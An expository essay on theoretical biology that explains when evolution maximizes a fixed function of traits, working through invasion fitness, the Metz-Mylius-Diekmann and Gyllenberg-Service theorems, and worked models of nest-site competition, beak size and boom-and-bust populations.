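# When Evolution Maximizes Something: Conditions for an Optimization Principle

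## Fitness, environment and invasion: the concepts needed

Natural selection spreads heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, and biologists have long used this to calculate which traits should evolve. To predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or at what age a fish should mature, they choose a measure of success, write it as a function of the trait, add the constraints (a larger clutch leaves less food per chick) and find the maximum. An *optimization principle* is a function of traits alone whose maximum gives the outcome of evolution, whatever the constraints.

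But organisms also change the conditions they live in, by eating the food and occupying the nest sites, so a trait that is advantageous while rare may stop being so once most of the population has it. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) proved that evolution maximizes a fixed function of traits only under a narrow condition on how the environment acts on fitness. They begin by addressing a confusion about what "fitness" refers to.

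### Maximized, yet always equal to one

A common measure of success is R0, the average number of offspring that an individual produces over its lifetime, counting individuals that die young. (For a pathogen, R0 is the average number of new infections that one infection causes.) Many authors who write about life histories (the timing of growth, reproduction and death) hold that evolution maximizes R0. They often add that R0 must equal 1, because crowding eventually stops any population from growing and an average individual then replaces only itself. Metz and colleagues call this addition confusing. If R0 equals 1 both before and after selection acts, it is hard to say what selection has increased.

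A model from the same paper clarifies this. Birds need nest sites to breed, and there are too few. Each spring the birds that survived the winter draw lots for the sites, and the losers drop out of the population. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises 3 young a season, and adults and young each have a one-half chance of surviving the winter. The 100 breeders and their 300 young then leave 200 survivors, so a bird entering the spring draw has an even chance of getting a site. Allowing for winter deaths and later draws, it breeds in two-thirds of a season on average. Each season of breeding yields an average of 1.5 young that survive to enter a draw, so a bird entering the draw produces an average of 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 such young over the rest of its life.

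Suppose a mutant appears that raises 4 young. While it is rare, the chance of drawing a site doesn't change, so the mutant also averages two-thirds of a breeding season over its lifetime. But each breeding season yields 2 surviving young, so its R0 is 1.33 and it spreads. Once it has taken over, 250 birds compete for the 100 sites, the chance of getting a site falls to 0.4, and the mutant's R0 falls to 1. Any remaining birds of the old type would have an R0 of only 0.75.

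| | R0 of birds raising 3 young | R0 of birds raising 4 young |
|---|---|---|
| Where birds raising 3 young are common | 1 | 1.33 |
| Where birds raising 4 young are common | 0.75 | 1 |

Selection compares the entries within a row, where both types live in the same environment. The statement that R0 equals 1 applies to the diagonal, where each type lives in the environment it has produced. R0 depends on both the trait and the environment, and the notation should show both. The two statements conflict only if R0 is written as a property of the bird alone.

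### Fitness as a function of two arguments

For the same reason Metz and colleagues write fitness as ρ(X, E). Here X is the trait, which may be one number or a list of them, and E is the environment. They define fitness by a thought experiment: put a clone of type X into environment E, let it multiply without affecting that environment, and measure its average rate of exponential growth over a very long time. If N(t) is the size of the clone at time t, then

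ρ(X, E) = the limit, as t grows, of (1/t) ln[N(t)/N(0)].

The long time lets a fluctuating environment run through a representative sample of good and bad years and lets the clone settle into a steady mix of ages and sizes. In the nest-site model conditions are constant, and one year is enough. The mutant multiplies by 1.25 a year when rare, so its fitness is ln 1.25, or about 0.22 per year.

The environment, E, here includes everything outside an individual that influences its births, its deaths and its effects on others, such as temperature, predators and other members of its own species. The density of competitors is therefore part of E, yet the thought experiment requires that the growing clone leaves E unchanged, which Metz and colleagues call a "mental somersault". This assumption is justified because a new mutant is so rare in a large, well-mixed population that the established type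 alone, in effect, determines the conditions both experience.

The established type is the *resident* and the newcomer is the *mutant*. Write E_X for the environment that a resident X brings about once its population has settled down, whether to a constant density or to persistent cycles. The *invasion fitness* of a mutant Y is then

s(Y|X) = ρ(Y, E_X),

which Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, suggest reading aloud as the fitness of Y in an X background. Behind this formula lies a loop, the *environmental feedback*: residents determine the environment, the environment determines which mutants can spread, and a successful mutant becomes part of the next resident population.

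Evolutionary game theory brought into biology the idea that success depends on what others are doing as well as on one's own strategy. In *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) trace the theory to William Hamilton in 1967 and to John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. In *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) extended the idea to populations with complicated life cycles and fluctuating environments by taking the long-run growth rate of a rare invader as the general measure of fitness. They noted that there is no general sense in which evolution maximizes this growth rate.

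A resident's fitness in its own environment is always zero, s(X|X) = 0. A resident persists by definition, so its density does not fall to zero, and because resources are finite, it does not rise without limit. Its long-term average growth rate can therefore be neither negative nor positive. This holds for populations that cycle or fluctuate chaotically as well as for constant ones, and in a constant environment it is equivalent to R0 = 1.

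### Why the sign is enough

If s(Y|X) is negative, the mutant dies out, however often the mutation recurs. If s(Y|X) is positive, the mutant can spread, but it starts as a single individual and may die out by chance. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, recall a 1927 result by J.B.S. Haldane for a mutant with a small advantage. If residents leave one surviving offspring each on average and the mutant leaves 1.01, the mutant escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2 percent. But favourable mutations recur, so one that fails many times can still spread later.

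The sign of s therefore determines whether a step can happen, and its size affects how soon. Signs also help predict what follows an invasion. When s(Y|X) is positive and s(X|Y) is negative, the old resident X cannot recover from rarity, and Y replaces it. When both are positive, each type increases when rare and the two coexist. This reasoning assumes clonal reproduction and mutations rare enough that one contest ends before the next begins.

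Since only the sign of invasion fitness matters for these questions, any quantity with the same sign can be used in its place as a *fitness proxy*. Proxies are often much easier to calculate than ρ, but each depends on assumptions about the ecology. For example, biologists who study foraging often use the rate of energy intake, but Gyllenberg, Metz and Service point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (2011) that a higher intake may do an animal little good if it has to feed where predators hunt.

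The standard proxy for ρ is the logarithm of R0, which works in any constant environment. In such an environment, ρ is called r, the exponential growth rate of the type. In the simplest case, individuals give birth at rate b and die at rate d, so r = b − d. An average life lasts 1/d, so R0 = b/d. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, for example, R0 is 2 and r is 0.1. Both ln R0 and r are positive exactly when b exceeds d.

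The general argument is hardly longer. Let Λ(a) be the average rate at which an individual produces offspring at age a, counting those already dead by that age as producing none. Adding this up over all ages gives R0. The growth rate r is the solution of

∫ e^(−ra) Λ(a) da = 1,

an equation in which the exponential factor discounts late births, because in a growing population an early child has more time to leave descendants. At r = 0 the discount disappears and the left-hand side is just R0. As r rises, the left-hand side falls. If R0 is greater than 1, it therefore takes a positive r to bring the integral down to 1, and if R0 is less than 1 it takes a negative one. So r and ln R0 always have the same sign.

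r and R0 agree on whether a type can invade, but they need not rank types in the same order. A second type with b = 0.6 and d = 0.4 has a lower R0 than the first (1.5 against 2) but a higher r (0.2 against 0.1), and both types can invade this environment. For mutants close to the resident, r and R0 do increase together. Metz and Geritz give the approximation that r equals ln R0 divided by the average age at which residents give birth. In the nest-site model, R0 is 1.33 and that age is 1.33 years, so the approximation gives an r of about 0.216, close to the exact 0.223.

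### The best trait in the environment it creates

Evolution stops at a trait that no mutant can invade, called an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS). Gyllenberg and his co-authors prefer "evolutionarily steady strategy", because the definition does not guarantee that a population starting with a different trait will evolve towards it.

One can express the definition as a condition on a loop. For each environment E, find the trait with the highest fitness in it, and call that trait X_opt(E). For each trait X, find the environment E_X that it produces as a resident. An ESS is a trait X* for which

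X_opt(E_X*) = X*.

X* is the best trait in the environment that X* itself creates. The resident's fitness there is zero, so every alternative has a fitness of zero or less. In that one environment, X* maximizes both r and ln R0, so one can use either.

A model of competition for seeds, which Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation*, use as a worked example, shows the loop at work. The trait x is beak size, measured as a deviation from the size that suits the most abundant seeds. A resident population with beak size x settles at the density K(x) = 1 − x², which is greatest at x = 0 and falls to nothing at −1 and 1. Birds with similar beaks compete for the same seeds, and the strength of competition between sizes x and y is a(y, x) = exp[−(y − x)²/(2σ²)], where σ is the range of beak sizes over which competition is felt. With the growth rate of an uncrowded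 population set to 1, the invasion fitness is

s(y|x) = 1 − a(y, x) K(x)/K(y).

Setting y = x gives zero, as it must. If σ = 1 and the resident has beak size 0.5, the fittest mutant has a beak size of about −0.38, on the other side of the optimum for abundance, where seeds are still plentiful and it shares fewer of them with the residents. That beak size is not an ESS either, because residents with it would create a different environment with a different best reply, and only x = 0 is the best reply to itself.

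This also creates a problem for the ordinary practice of maximizing some measure of success. To find X* by maximizing fitness, one needs to know the environment E_X*, which depends on X*. Dieckmann and Ferrière conclude that this kind of maximization cannot recover an ESS unless one already knows it. Yet biologists who calculate optimal traits often predict what they observe rather well, and Gyllenberg and colleagues explain why. A field biologist measures food supply and death rates in a population that has already evolved, so the measured environment is E_X*, and maximizing fitness in it correctly gives X*. The method fails to predict the effects of a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, because the population's evolutionary response will change the environment again.

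### Selection gradients and pairwise invasibility plots

Searching every trait for its best reply is laborious, and most mutations have small effects anyway. For small steps it is enough to know whether mutants slightly above the resident or slightly below it have positive fitness. The *selection gradient* gives the answer:

D(x) = the derivative of s(y|x) with respect to y, evaluated at y = x.

Near the resident, s(y|x) is approximately D(x)(y − x), since s(x|x) is zero. Where D(x) is positive, slightly larger trait values invade and replace the resident, and where it is negative, slightly smaller ones do. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, introduced the name *singular strategy* for a trait value at which D(x) is zero. In the beak model, D(x) = −2x/(1 − x²) is positive below zero and negative above it, so the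 population evolves towards x = 0, the only singular strategy.

For a single trait, a *pairwise invasibility plot* shows the sign of s for every pair of resident and mutant. The horizontal axis gives the resident's trait and the vertical axis the mutant's. Each point has a plus if the mutant can invade the resident and a minus if it cannot, so the vertical line through a resident's trait shows which mutants can invade it. Fitness is always zero on the diagonal, where mutant and resident are the same.

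In the beak model with σ = 1, both axes run from −1 to 1. On the vertical line through a resident of −0.5, the signs are minus up to the diagonal, plus from there to about 0.83, and minus above that. The line through 0.5 is the mirror image, with pluses from about −0.83 up to the diagonal. The pluses therefore fill two wedges, one above the diagonal on the left and one below it on the right. The wedges meet at the centre, where a second line of zero fitness crosses the diagonal, and any such crossing marks a singular strategy.

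Evolution follows a staircase on the plot. If the resident is at −0.5, a mutant at −0.4 lies in the plus region, so it invades and becomes the new resident. The vertical line at −0.4 on the horizontal axis then shows which mutants can invade next. Small steps stay close to the diagonal and lead to the centre. The vertical line through the centre shows whether mutants can invade a population that has arrived there. With σ = 1, every point on this line off the diagonal is a minus, so x = 0 is an ESS and evolution stops there. With σ = 0.5, the value plotted in Geritz et al. (2004), the gradient is the same and the population still evolves to x = 0, but nearby points on the line are pluses, so the singular strategy is a fitness minimum that mutants on either side can invade.

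## The theorem: optimization requires one-dimensional monotone feedback

In the beak model with σ = 1, the ESS is x = 0, so maximizing −x², −|x|, or any other function that peaks at 0 gives the right answer. Anyone who has already found an ESS can write down such a function. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that optimization principles in this loose sense always exist and are totally uninformative.

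The definition excludes them by requiring an optimization principle, ψ(X), to give the right answer under any constraints, that is, for any set of traits the organisms might be able to have. The function −x² fails this test. Suppose birds could develop only two beak sizes, 0.5 and −0.38. Since −x² is higher at −0.38, that size should take over. But a rare bird of either size can invade a population of the other (s(−0.38|0.5) is about 0.40 and s(0.5|−0.38) about 0.23), so both sizes persist.

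The clause about constraints also reflects how biologists use optimization. They specify the constraints separately from the quantity to be maximized, which makes sense only if that quantity stays the same when the constraints change.

### Two conditions and one formula

Metz and colleagues stated the conditions for an optimization principle in a 1996 working paper. The paper was set aside after some early rejections, and Metz, Mylius and Diekmann published an extended version, *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, in 2008. The theorem concerns only the sign of ρ(X, E), and only environments that some resident population can produce.

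The *trait condition* holds if there are a function ψ(X), whose values are single numbers, and a function α(ψ, E), which increases with ψ, such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign α(ψ(X), E).

An organism may have any number of evolving traits, but only their effect on ψ matters to whether its type can grow, and a higher ψ is an advantage in every environment.

The *environment condition* holds if there are a function φ(E), whose values are single numbers, and a function β(X, φ), which increases with φ, such that

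sign ρ(X, E) = sign β(X, φ(E)).

Light, food, predators and competitors may all vary, but they affect the sign of a type's fitness only through φ. A rise in φ can turn a type's fitness from negative to positive but never the reverse, so φ measures environmental quality for every type.

According to the theorem, an optimization principle exists if and only if the trait condition holds, and the trait condition holds if and only if the environment condition does. It is then possible to choose ψ and φ so that

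sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)], with ψ(X) = −φ(E_X).

(Gyllenberg and colleagues swap the two letters.) One can read ψ(X) as a type's ability to cope and −φ(E) as the harshness of the environment, so a type grows wherever its ability exceeds the harshness. A resident neither grows nor declines in its own environment, so its ability equals the harshness there.

The trait condition is a careful version of the usual argument for optimization, that a more efficient organism has higher fitness. Metz and colleagues remark that this argument needs the words "in any relevant environment", which biologists rarely add. The environment condition is less obvious but often easier to check, because a modeler can see how crowding or food supply enters the equations.

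### The proof

A resident X has zero fitness in its own environment, so under the trait condition α(ψ(X), E_X) = 0. A mutant Y lives in the same environment, and α increases with ψ, so α(ψ(Y), E_X) is positive if ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X) and negative if it is smaller. The mutant therefore invades exactly when its ψ is higher. In any set of possible traits, the type with the highest ψ can invade all the others and none of them can invade it, so ψ is an optimization principle.

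The trait condition also implies the formula with the sum. Each environment E has a value of ψ at which a type neither grows nor declines, because the resident that produced E has such a value. We call this value −φ(E). Types with a higher ψ grow and types with a lower ψ decline, so the sign of ρ is the sign of ψ(X) + φ(E).

If we start instead from the environment condition, φ is given and we construct ψ by setting ψ(X) = −φ(E_X). The resident's fitness is zero, so β(X, φ(E_X)) = 0. Because β increases with φ, type X grows exactly when φ(E) > φ(E_X), that is, when ψ(X) + φ(E) > 0.

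The converse is more surprising. If the outcome of evolution under every constraint maximizes some function ψ, then traits and environments must each act through a single number, whatever else is true of the model.

"Every constraint" includes constraints that leave only two possible types, X₁ and X₂. If ψ(X₁) is greater than ψ(X₂), evolution must end with X₁ alone, so X₁ can invade X₂, and X₂ declines when it is rare among X₁. If the two values are equal, neither type has an advantage over the other. In each case

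sign s(X₁|X₂) = sign [ψ(X₁) − ψ(X₂)].

Any two types can form such a set, so the equation holds for every pair. Now assign to each environment E_X the number φ(E_X) = −ψ(X). This is consistent even if two types produce the same environment, since both then have zero fitness in it, neither can invade the other, and their values of ψ must be equal. Invasion fitness s(X₁|X₂) is just ρ(X₁, E) in the environment that X₂ has produced, so the equation becomes

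sign ρ(X₁, E) = sign [ψ(X₁) + φ(E)].

This is the formula in the theorem. The trait condition and the environment condition both follow from it, with ψ + φ as both α and β. Metz and colleagues extend the argument to environments that several coexisting types produce together. All of these types have zero fitness there, so they must have the same ψ.

The pairwise equation also shows that ψ is unique up to an increasing transformation, because any two optimization principles must put every pair of types in the same order. For example, if ψ is an optimization principle, then so are 2ψ, ψ³ and e^ψ. ψ therefore ranks the types, but the sizes of the differences between its values have no meaning of their own.

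### Why the environment gets worse

A *pessimization principle* is a function φ(E) such that evolution minimizes φ(E_X) under every constraint on the traits. Metz and colleagues also call it a *Verelendungs* principle, from the German word for impoverishment. Since ψ(X) = −φ(E_X), the type with the highest ψ also leaves the environment with the lowest φ. Every optimization principle therefore comes with a pessimization principle, and vice versa.

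The reason is ecological. A resident population grows until conditions are just bad enough to stop it. A mutant that can still grow under those conditions makes them worse as it spreads, and the old resident, which could only just persist before, dies out. Each replacement raises ψ and lowers φ, so, as Metz and Geritz put it, only the best possible types survive in the worst possible environment. Ecologists knew special cases long before the theorem. If crowding harms every type and nothing else in the environment responds to the population, evolution maximizes population density. If a single resource limits growth, evolution drives that resource down.

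Since every successful mutant has a higher ψ than the type it replaces, evolution cannot cycle. But if mutations have only small effects and ψ has several peaks, a population can end at a local peak rather than the highest one. The type at the peak must also be able to sustain a population.

A pessimization principle also makes an ESS easier to calculate, because one need not work out E_X in full. It is enough to solve β(X, φ) = 0 for each trait X, which gives the environmental quality φ at which that type breaks even, and then find the trait with the lowest value.

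### Birds competing for nest sites

The nest-site model of the previous section meets the conditions in a transparent way. With S sites, n birds in the spring draw, M(X) young per breeding bird and a chance p of surviving the winter, one bird in this year's draw leaves an average of p(1 + M)S/n birds in next year's. Fitness is the logarithm of this number:

ρ(X, E) = ln[pS(1 + M(X))] − ln n.

(If n fluctuates, the long-run average of its logarithm replaces ln n.) The trait appears only in the first term and the environment only in the second, so the two terms can serve as ψ(X) and φ(E). With 100 sites and one-half survival, ψ is ln 200 for birds that raise 3 young and ln 250 for birds that raise 4. As residents they bring n to 200 and 250 respectively, so more birds enter the draw when the better type is resident.

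Many other pairs are possible. The number of young, M, ranks the types in the same order and is a more natural measure of success. The table shows three pairs that work, with the sum ψ + φ for each type at both levels of crowding.

| ψ(X) and φ(E) | 3 young, n = 200 | 4 young, n = 200 | 3 young, n = 250 | 4 young, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln[pS(1 + M)] and −ln n | 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 | 0 |
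| M and 1 − n/(pS) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1/[pS(1 + M)] and 1/n | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |

The signs are the same in every row, although the numbers differ. But ψ and φ must come from the same row. For example, M is a valid optimization principle and 1/n a valid pessimization principle, but their sum is always positive, which would mean that every type grows however crowded the draw is. Metz and colleagues warn that a ψ and a φ found separately usually do not match.

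They also use the example to warn that someone looking for φ among the limiting factors could easily pick the wrong variable. Nest sites mechanically limit the birds, but the number of sites never changes. The feedback comes through the number of competitors in the draw, which is the part of the environment that responds to the birds.

Adding a constraint is also easy. Suppose raising more young exhausts the family, so p depends on the trait as well. Evolution then maximizes p(X)[1 + M(X)]. If birds can raise 3 young with a survival of 0.50, 4 with 0.45 or 5 with 0.35, the values are 2.0, 2.25 and 2.1, and evolution leads to 4 young. Evolution still maximizes the same quantity if harsher winters change these options. If they cut the survival of families with 4 young to 0.38 and left the others as they were, the value for 4 young would fall to 1.9 and evolution would lead to 5.

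In a variant of the model, losers of the draw stay in the population and try again the next year, and winter survival varies from year to year. Raising more young is still an advantage whatever the sequence of good and bad years, so M is an optimization principle, and by the theorem a pessimization principle φ must exist too. φ is minus the number of young a type would have to raise to just break even in a given environment. Knowing that φ exists is of little practical help for this model, because calculating it requires knowing how often each level of crowding occurs, and in general the only way to find that out is to simulate the population.

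### A population that booms and crashes

The nest-site population settles at a constant size, but the theorem does not depend on this. Metz and colleagues illustrate the point with a model in which a type's numbers change from year to year according to

n(t+1) = a f(E(t))^b n(t).

E(t) measures crowding, and f falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding increases. The trait X consists of three numbers, a, b and c. Reproduction in a boom, when there is no crowding, is a. The exponent b is sensitivity to crowding, so 1/b measures the ability to cope with a bust. Each individual's impact on the shared environment is c, the amount it adds to E(t). With f(E) = 1/(1 + E) and a single type, this is a model that Michael Hassell, John Lawton and Robert May made popular in 1976, and ecologists have since used it as a test case for chaotic population dynamics.

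To find the fitness, take logarithms and average over a long time. With φ(E) as the long-run average of ln f(E(t)),

ρ(X, E) = ln a + b φ(E).

Since b is positive, fitness increases with φ for every type, and the environment condition holds. A resident's fitness is zero in its own environment, so φ(E_X) = −ln(a)/b. It follows that evolution maximizes

ψ(X) = ln(a)/b.

For example, a cautious type might have a = 10 and b = 2, and a prolific type a = 20 and b = 4. The prolific type reproduces twice as much in a boom, but its ψ is 0.75, against 1.15 for the cautious type. With f(E) = 1/(1 + E), a population of the cautious type settles at a constant size, while a population of the prolific type overshoots and keeps fluctuating. We can tell whether the cautious type can invade without calculating these fluctuations, because whatever form they take, the prolific type's average growth over them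 is zero, which fixes φ at −0.75. The cautious type's fitness in this environment is 2.30 − 2 × 0.75, or about 0.80, so it invades. In a population of the cautious type, the prolific type's fitness is about −1.61, so it cannot invade.

ψ does not depend on the impact c. A type that does more damage to the shared environment reaches a lower population size but produces the same φ, so its impact neither helps nor hurts it in competition with other types. Gyllenberg and colleagues add the plausible constraint that types that reproduce more in a boom are also more sensitive to crowding. The trait with the highest ln(a)/b then generally lies in the region where the population settles at a constant size, so evolution in this model leads away from chaos.

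### Actual and effective dimension

In the boom-and-bust model, the environment is an endless series of good and bad years, which no finite list of numbers can describe. Yet it affects fitness only through one average. Biologists therefore define the *effective dimension* of the environment as the number of environmental variables that independently influence the sign of invasion fitness.

The sign of fitness can depend on fewer variables than fitness itself. Suppose a type has birth rate λ and death rate μ under ideal conditions, and the environment multiplies births by u and deaths by v. The growth rate is then r = uλ − vμ, which depends on both u and v, so the environment acts on r in two dimensions. But r is positive exactly when λ/μ is greater than v/u, so its sign depends on the environment only through the ratio u/v. The effective dimension is therefore one, with ψ = ln(λ/μ) and φ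 = ln(u/v). If we had used R0 instead, which here is (λ/μ)(u/v), the environment would have appeared one-dimensional. Metz and Geritz point out that the apparent dimension can change with the choice of fitness measure, but the effective dimension is the same for every fitness proxy.

Because only the sign matters, an optimization principle need not show which type grows faster. In the boom-and-bust model ρ equals b(ψ + φ), and the factor b differs between types. A type with a = 100 and b = 4 has the same ψ as the cautious type. When φ is −1, it grows at a rate of 0.61 and the cautious type at 0.30. When φ is −1.3, both decline, at rates of −0.59 and −0.30. So which type has the higher fitness depends on the environment, but both break even at the same φ. Metz and colleagues report that in this model ρ itself, unlike its sign, cannot be written as an increasing function of some ψ(X) in each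 environment. A theorem about the size of fitness would therefore have excluded the model, even though maximizing ln(a)/b correctly gives the outcome of evolution.

### Why one number is not enough

The environment condition also requires that a rise in φ never harms any type. Suppose we drop this monotonicity requirement and ask only that the sign of fitness depend on a single environmental number. Metz and Geritz argue, under some simplifying assumptions, that this weaker condition still rules out most coexistence. Two types can live together permanently only if both have zero fitness at the same value of that number, which would be a coincidence. So unless two types match exactly, one generally displaces the other.

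Every pairwise contest can have a winner without the types forming a ranking. Suppose that types A, B and C, once established, hold the environmental number at 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and that their growth rates at these levels have the following signs.

| | Level 1 (A is resident) | Level 2 (B is resident) | Level 3 (C is resident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | − | + |
| Type B | + | 0 | − |
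| Type C | − | + | 0 |

B can invade A, C can invade B, and A can invade C, as in rock, paper, scissors. An optimization principle would need ψ(B) > ψ(A), ψ(C) > ψ(B), and ψ(A) > ψ(C), which is impossible. This happens even though the sign of each type's fitness depends on only one number, because a level that is good for one type can be bad for another. Going from level 1 to level 2 stops C's decline and B's growth, so neither level is better for every type, and "the worst environment" has no meaning.

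Monotone feedback rules out a cycle in which B can invade A, C can invade B, and A can invade C. If B can grow in the environment of A, B breaks even at a lower φ than A does. If C can grow in the environment of B, C breaks even at a still lower φ. The φ in the environment of C is therefore too low for A, which must decline. We can also use the signs of invasion fitness to test for an optimization principle when ψ and φ are unknown.

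### How often the conditions hold

Metz and colleagues call an optimization principle "a rather special property" of a model. Such principles are common in the life-history literature, they argue, because modelers, knowingly or not, shape their scenarios so that one exists. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise attribute this to a preference for simplifications that make the mathematics easier, and they warn readers not to assume that optimization is the default in the real world.

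This is a judgement about nature, since the theorem gives the condition but doesn't show how many real populations meet it. There is a good argument for it, though. Suppose young animals suffer mainly from a shortage of food and adults from a shortage of nest sites. A mutant that needs less food but has more trouble finding a site may do well where food is scarce and badly where sites are. Food and sites then act through a single number only if the order of environments from worst to best is the same for every type. Nothing in biology obviously makes the order the same, but a modeler does so by using one variable to represent all crowding.

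Later authors have largely accepted this conclusion. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that evolution only rarely optimizes populations or ecosystems, but they rely partly on Metz and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. It is more direct to ask which kinds of organism would meet the condition. Metz and colleagues stated it in purely mathematical terms and admitted that they could not say which physiological mechanisms satisfy it. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren later addressed part of this question by classifying life cycles according to the optimization principles they allow.

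## Ranking types by who can invade whom

To use the theorem of Metz and colleagues, a biologist needs a model of the environment that shows how crowding, food or predators affect each type's growth. But it is possible to find out whether an optimization principle exists from invasions alone. Gyllenberg and Service (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, proved that one exists if and only if the signs of invasion fitness meet two conditions for all types X, Y and Z:

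- *Sign antisymmetry*: s(Y|X) > 0 exactly when s(X|Y) < 0.
- *Sign transitivity*: if s(Y|X) ≥ 0 and s(Z|Y) ≥ 0, then s(Z|X) ≥ 0.

(Metz and Geritz print the conclusion of the transitivity condition as s(Z|Y) ≥ 0, which is a misprint because it only repeats a premise.) The theorem also requires mild continuity assumptions, which matter only when there are infinitely many types.

### What the conditions rule out

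If s(Y|X) and s(X|Y) are both negative, neither type can invade the other, and whichever established first stays. Ecologists call this *mutual exclusion*. If both are positive, the two types coexist, as birds with beak sizes 0.5 and −0.38 do in the beak model. In either case, an optimization principle would require both ψ(X) > ψ(Y) and ψ(Y) > ψ(X), which is impossible. Antisymmetry also excludes pairs in which only one of the two values is zero. For example, if s(Y|X) is −1 and s(X|Y) is 0, ψ(X) would have to be both greater than ψ(Y) and equal to it.

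Transitivity excludes rock-paper-scissors cycles. Three types from the boom-and-bust model, where ψ = ln(a)/b, illustrate the difference. Type A is the previous section's prolific type (a = 20, b = 4), type B is its cautious type (a = 10, b = 2), and type C is new (a = 15, b = 2). Their invasion fitnesses are as follows.

| Mutant | A is resident | B is resident | C is resident |
|---|---|---|---|
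| A | 0 | −1.61 | −2.42 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | −0.41 |
| C | 1.21 | 0.41 | 0 |

B can invade A, and C can invade both. The numbers on opposite sides of the diagonal have opposite signs, although their sizes differ. The table therefore passes, and the values of ψ (0.75 for A, 1.15 for B and 1.35 for C) give the ranking.

Suppose the contest between A and C had gone the other way. No values of a and b could produce this result, but another ecology might.

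| Mutant | A is resident | B is resident | C is resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.61 | 2.42 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | −0.41 |
| C | −1.21 | 0.41 | 0 |

The signs are still antisymmetric, but B can invade A, C can invade B, and A can invade C. As Gyllenberg and colleagues point out, one such cycle rules out an optimization principle, however many other types there are. Ties can also create a cycle. This happens if X and Y are neutral towards each other, and so are Y and Z, but X can invade Z.

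Transitivity is harder to satisfy as the number of types grows. With three types and no ties, antisymmetry leaves eight possible sign patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. With ten types, it leaves about 35 trillion patterns, and only one in ten million is a ranking. These proportions don't estimate how often optimization principles occur, because sign patterns in nature don't arise at random.

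### From a ranking to a function

The conditions are necessary. If ψ exists, the type with the higher ψ wins every contest, so a cycle of wins would require a type's ψ to be higher than itself.

For the converse, we rank Y at least as high as X if s(Y|X) ≥ 0. Antisymmetry makes any two types comparable, and transitivity makes the comparisons consistent, so the types form a ranking, possibly with ties. With finitely many types, we can let ψ(X) be the number of types that X can invade. In the table that passes, this gives 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

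Real numbers cannot represent every ranking of infinitely many types. Suppose types differ in two traits, each between 0 and 1. The type with the larger first trait always wins, and the second trait decides only when the first traits are equal. This ranking is consistent, but no ψ can represent it. Each value of the first trait would need its own interval of ψ values, and these intervals could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each value of the first trait would need a different fraction, but there are more values of the first trait than fractions.

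Gyllenberg and Service exclude such cases with two assumptions. The trait space must be a *separable metric space*, meaning that traits have distances between them and some countable set of traits comes arbitrarily close to every trait, as the fractions do on a line. Invasion fitness must also be continuous in the resident's trait and in the mutant's trait separately. The two-trait example violates continuity because a mutant that wins on its second trait would lose if its first trait were lower by any amount.

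Gyllenberg and Service adapt a proof by Georg Cantor, who showed that certain countable orderings all have the same structure as the fractions. A shorter way to construct ψ uses the fact that a separable metric space has a countable list of small regions such that any open set is a union of regions from the list. The nth region gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and ψ(X) is the total weight of the regions in which X can invade every type. If Y ranks above X, then Y can invade everything that X can, so ψ(Y) is at least as large as ψ(X). By continuity, Y can also invade every type sufficiently close to X, so some region that contains X counts towards ψ(Y). That region does not count towards ψ(X), because X cannot invade itself, so ψ(Y) is strictly larger. If X and Y tie, they can invade the same types and have the same ψ.

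This shows that ψ exists but does not give a usable formula for it. Metz and Geritz note that Gyllenberg and Service's construction takes infinitely many operations, so in practice one has to approximate ψ by random sampling. Finding a formula such as ln(a)/b still requires studying the ecology.

Economics has a very similar theorem (the comparison is ours). A utility function gives each option a number so that a person prefers the option with the higher number. Such a function can exist only if the person can compare any two options (completeness) and the preferences are transitive. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that these conditions are also sufficient under assumptions about separability and continuity much like those above. If we replace "prefers" with "can invade", ψ takes the place of utility.

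Ranking types by invasion is not exactly like ranking options by preference, because a person compares two options only once, whereas two types meet in two environments, one produced by each resident. Two types can therefore each invade the other, although nobody can strictly prefer tea to coffee and coffee to tea at the same time. Antisymmetry is part of what economists mean by "prefer", but in ecology it is a further condition that may fail.

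Kuzenkov and Morozov (2019), in *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework*, first rank one type above another if it displaces the other in the long run, and then define fitness as any function that preserves this ranking. In one of their examples, with three types, the ranking depends on which types are present at the start. When only two are present, the first type displaces the second, the second displaces the third, and the third displaces the first. When all three are present, each settles at one-third of the population, and none ranks above another.

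### Tests on a pairwise invasibility plot

Gyllenberg and colleagues describe how to check for an optimization principle by eye on a pairwise invasibility plot when there is a single trait.

Folding the plot along the diagonal tests for antisymmetry. Every plus should land on a minus, and the lines of zero fitness should land on themselves, a property called *skew symmetry*. The plot for the beak model with σ = 1 fails this test because types 0.5 and −0.5 can each invade the other, so a plus lands on a plus. The failure is also visible near the singular strategy. To land on itself, the second line of zero fitness must cross the diagonal at a right angle, with a slope of −1, but in the beak plot its slope there is −3.

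A skew-symmetric plot can still contain cycles. It does if some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes has minuses at two opposite corners and pluses or zeros at the other two. The beak plot contains such a rectangle, with residents −0.5 and 0.5 and mutants −0.7 and 0.7. The mutant 0.7 can invade −0.5 but not 0.5, which would rank 0.5 above −0.5. But the mutant −0.7 can invade 0.5 and not −0.5, which would reverse the ranking. An optimization principle exists if and only if the plot is skew-symmetric and contains no such rectangle.

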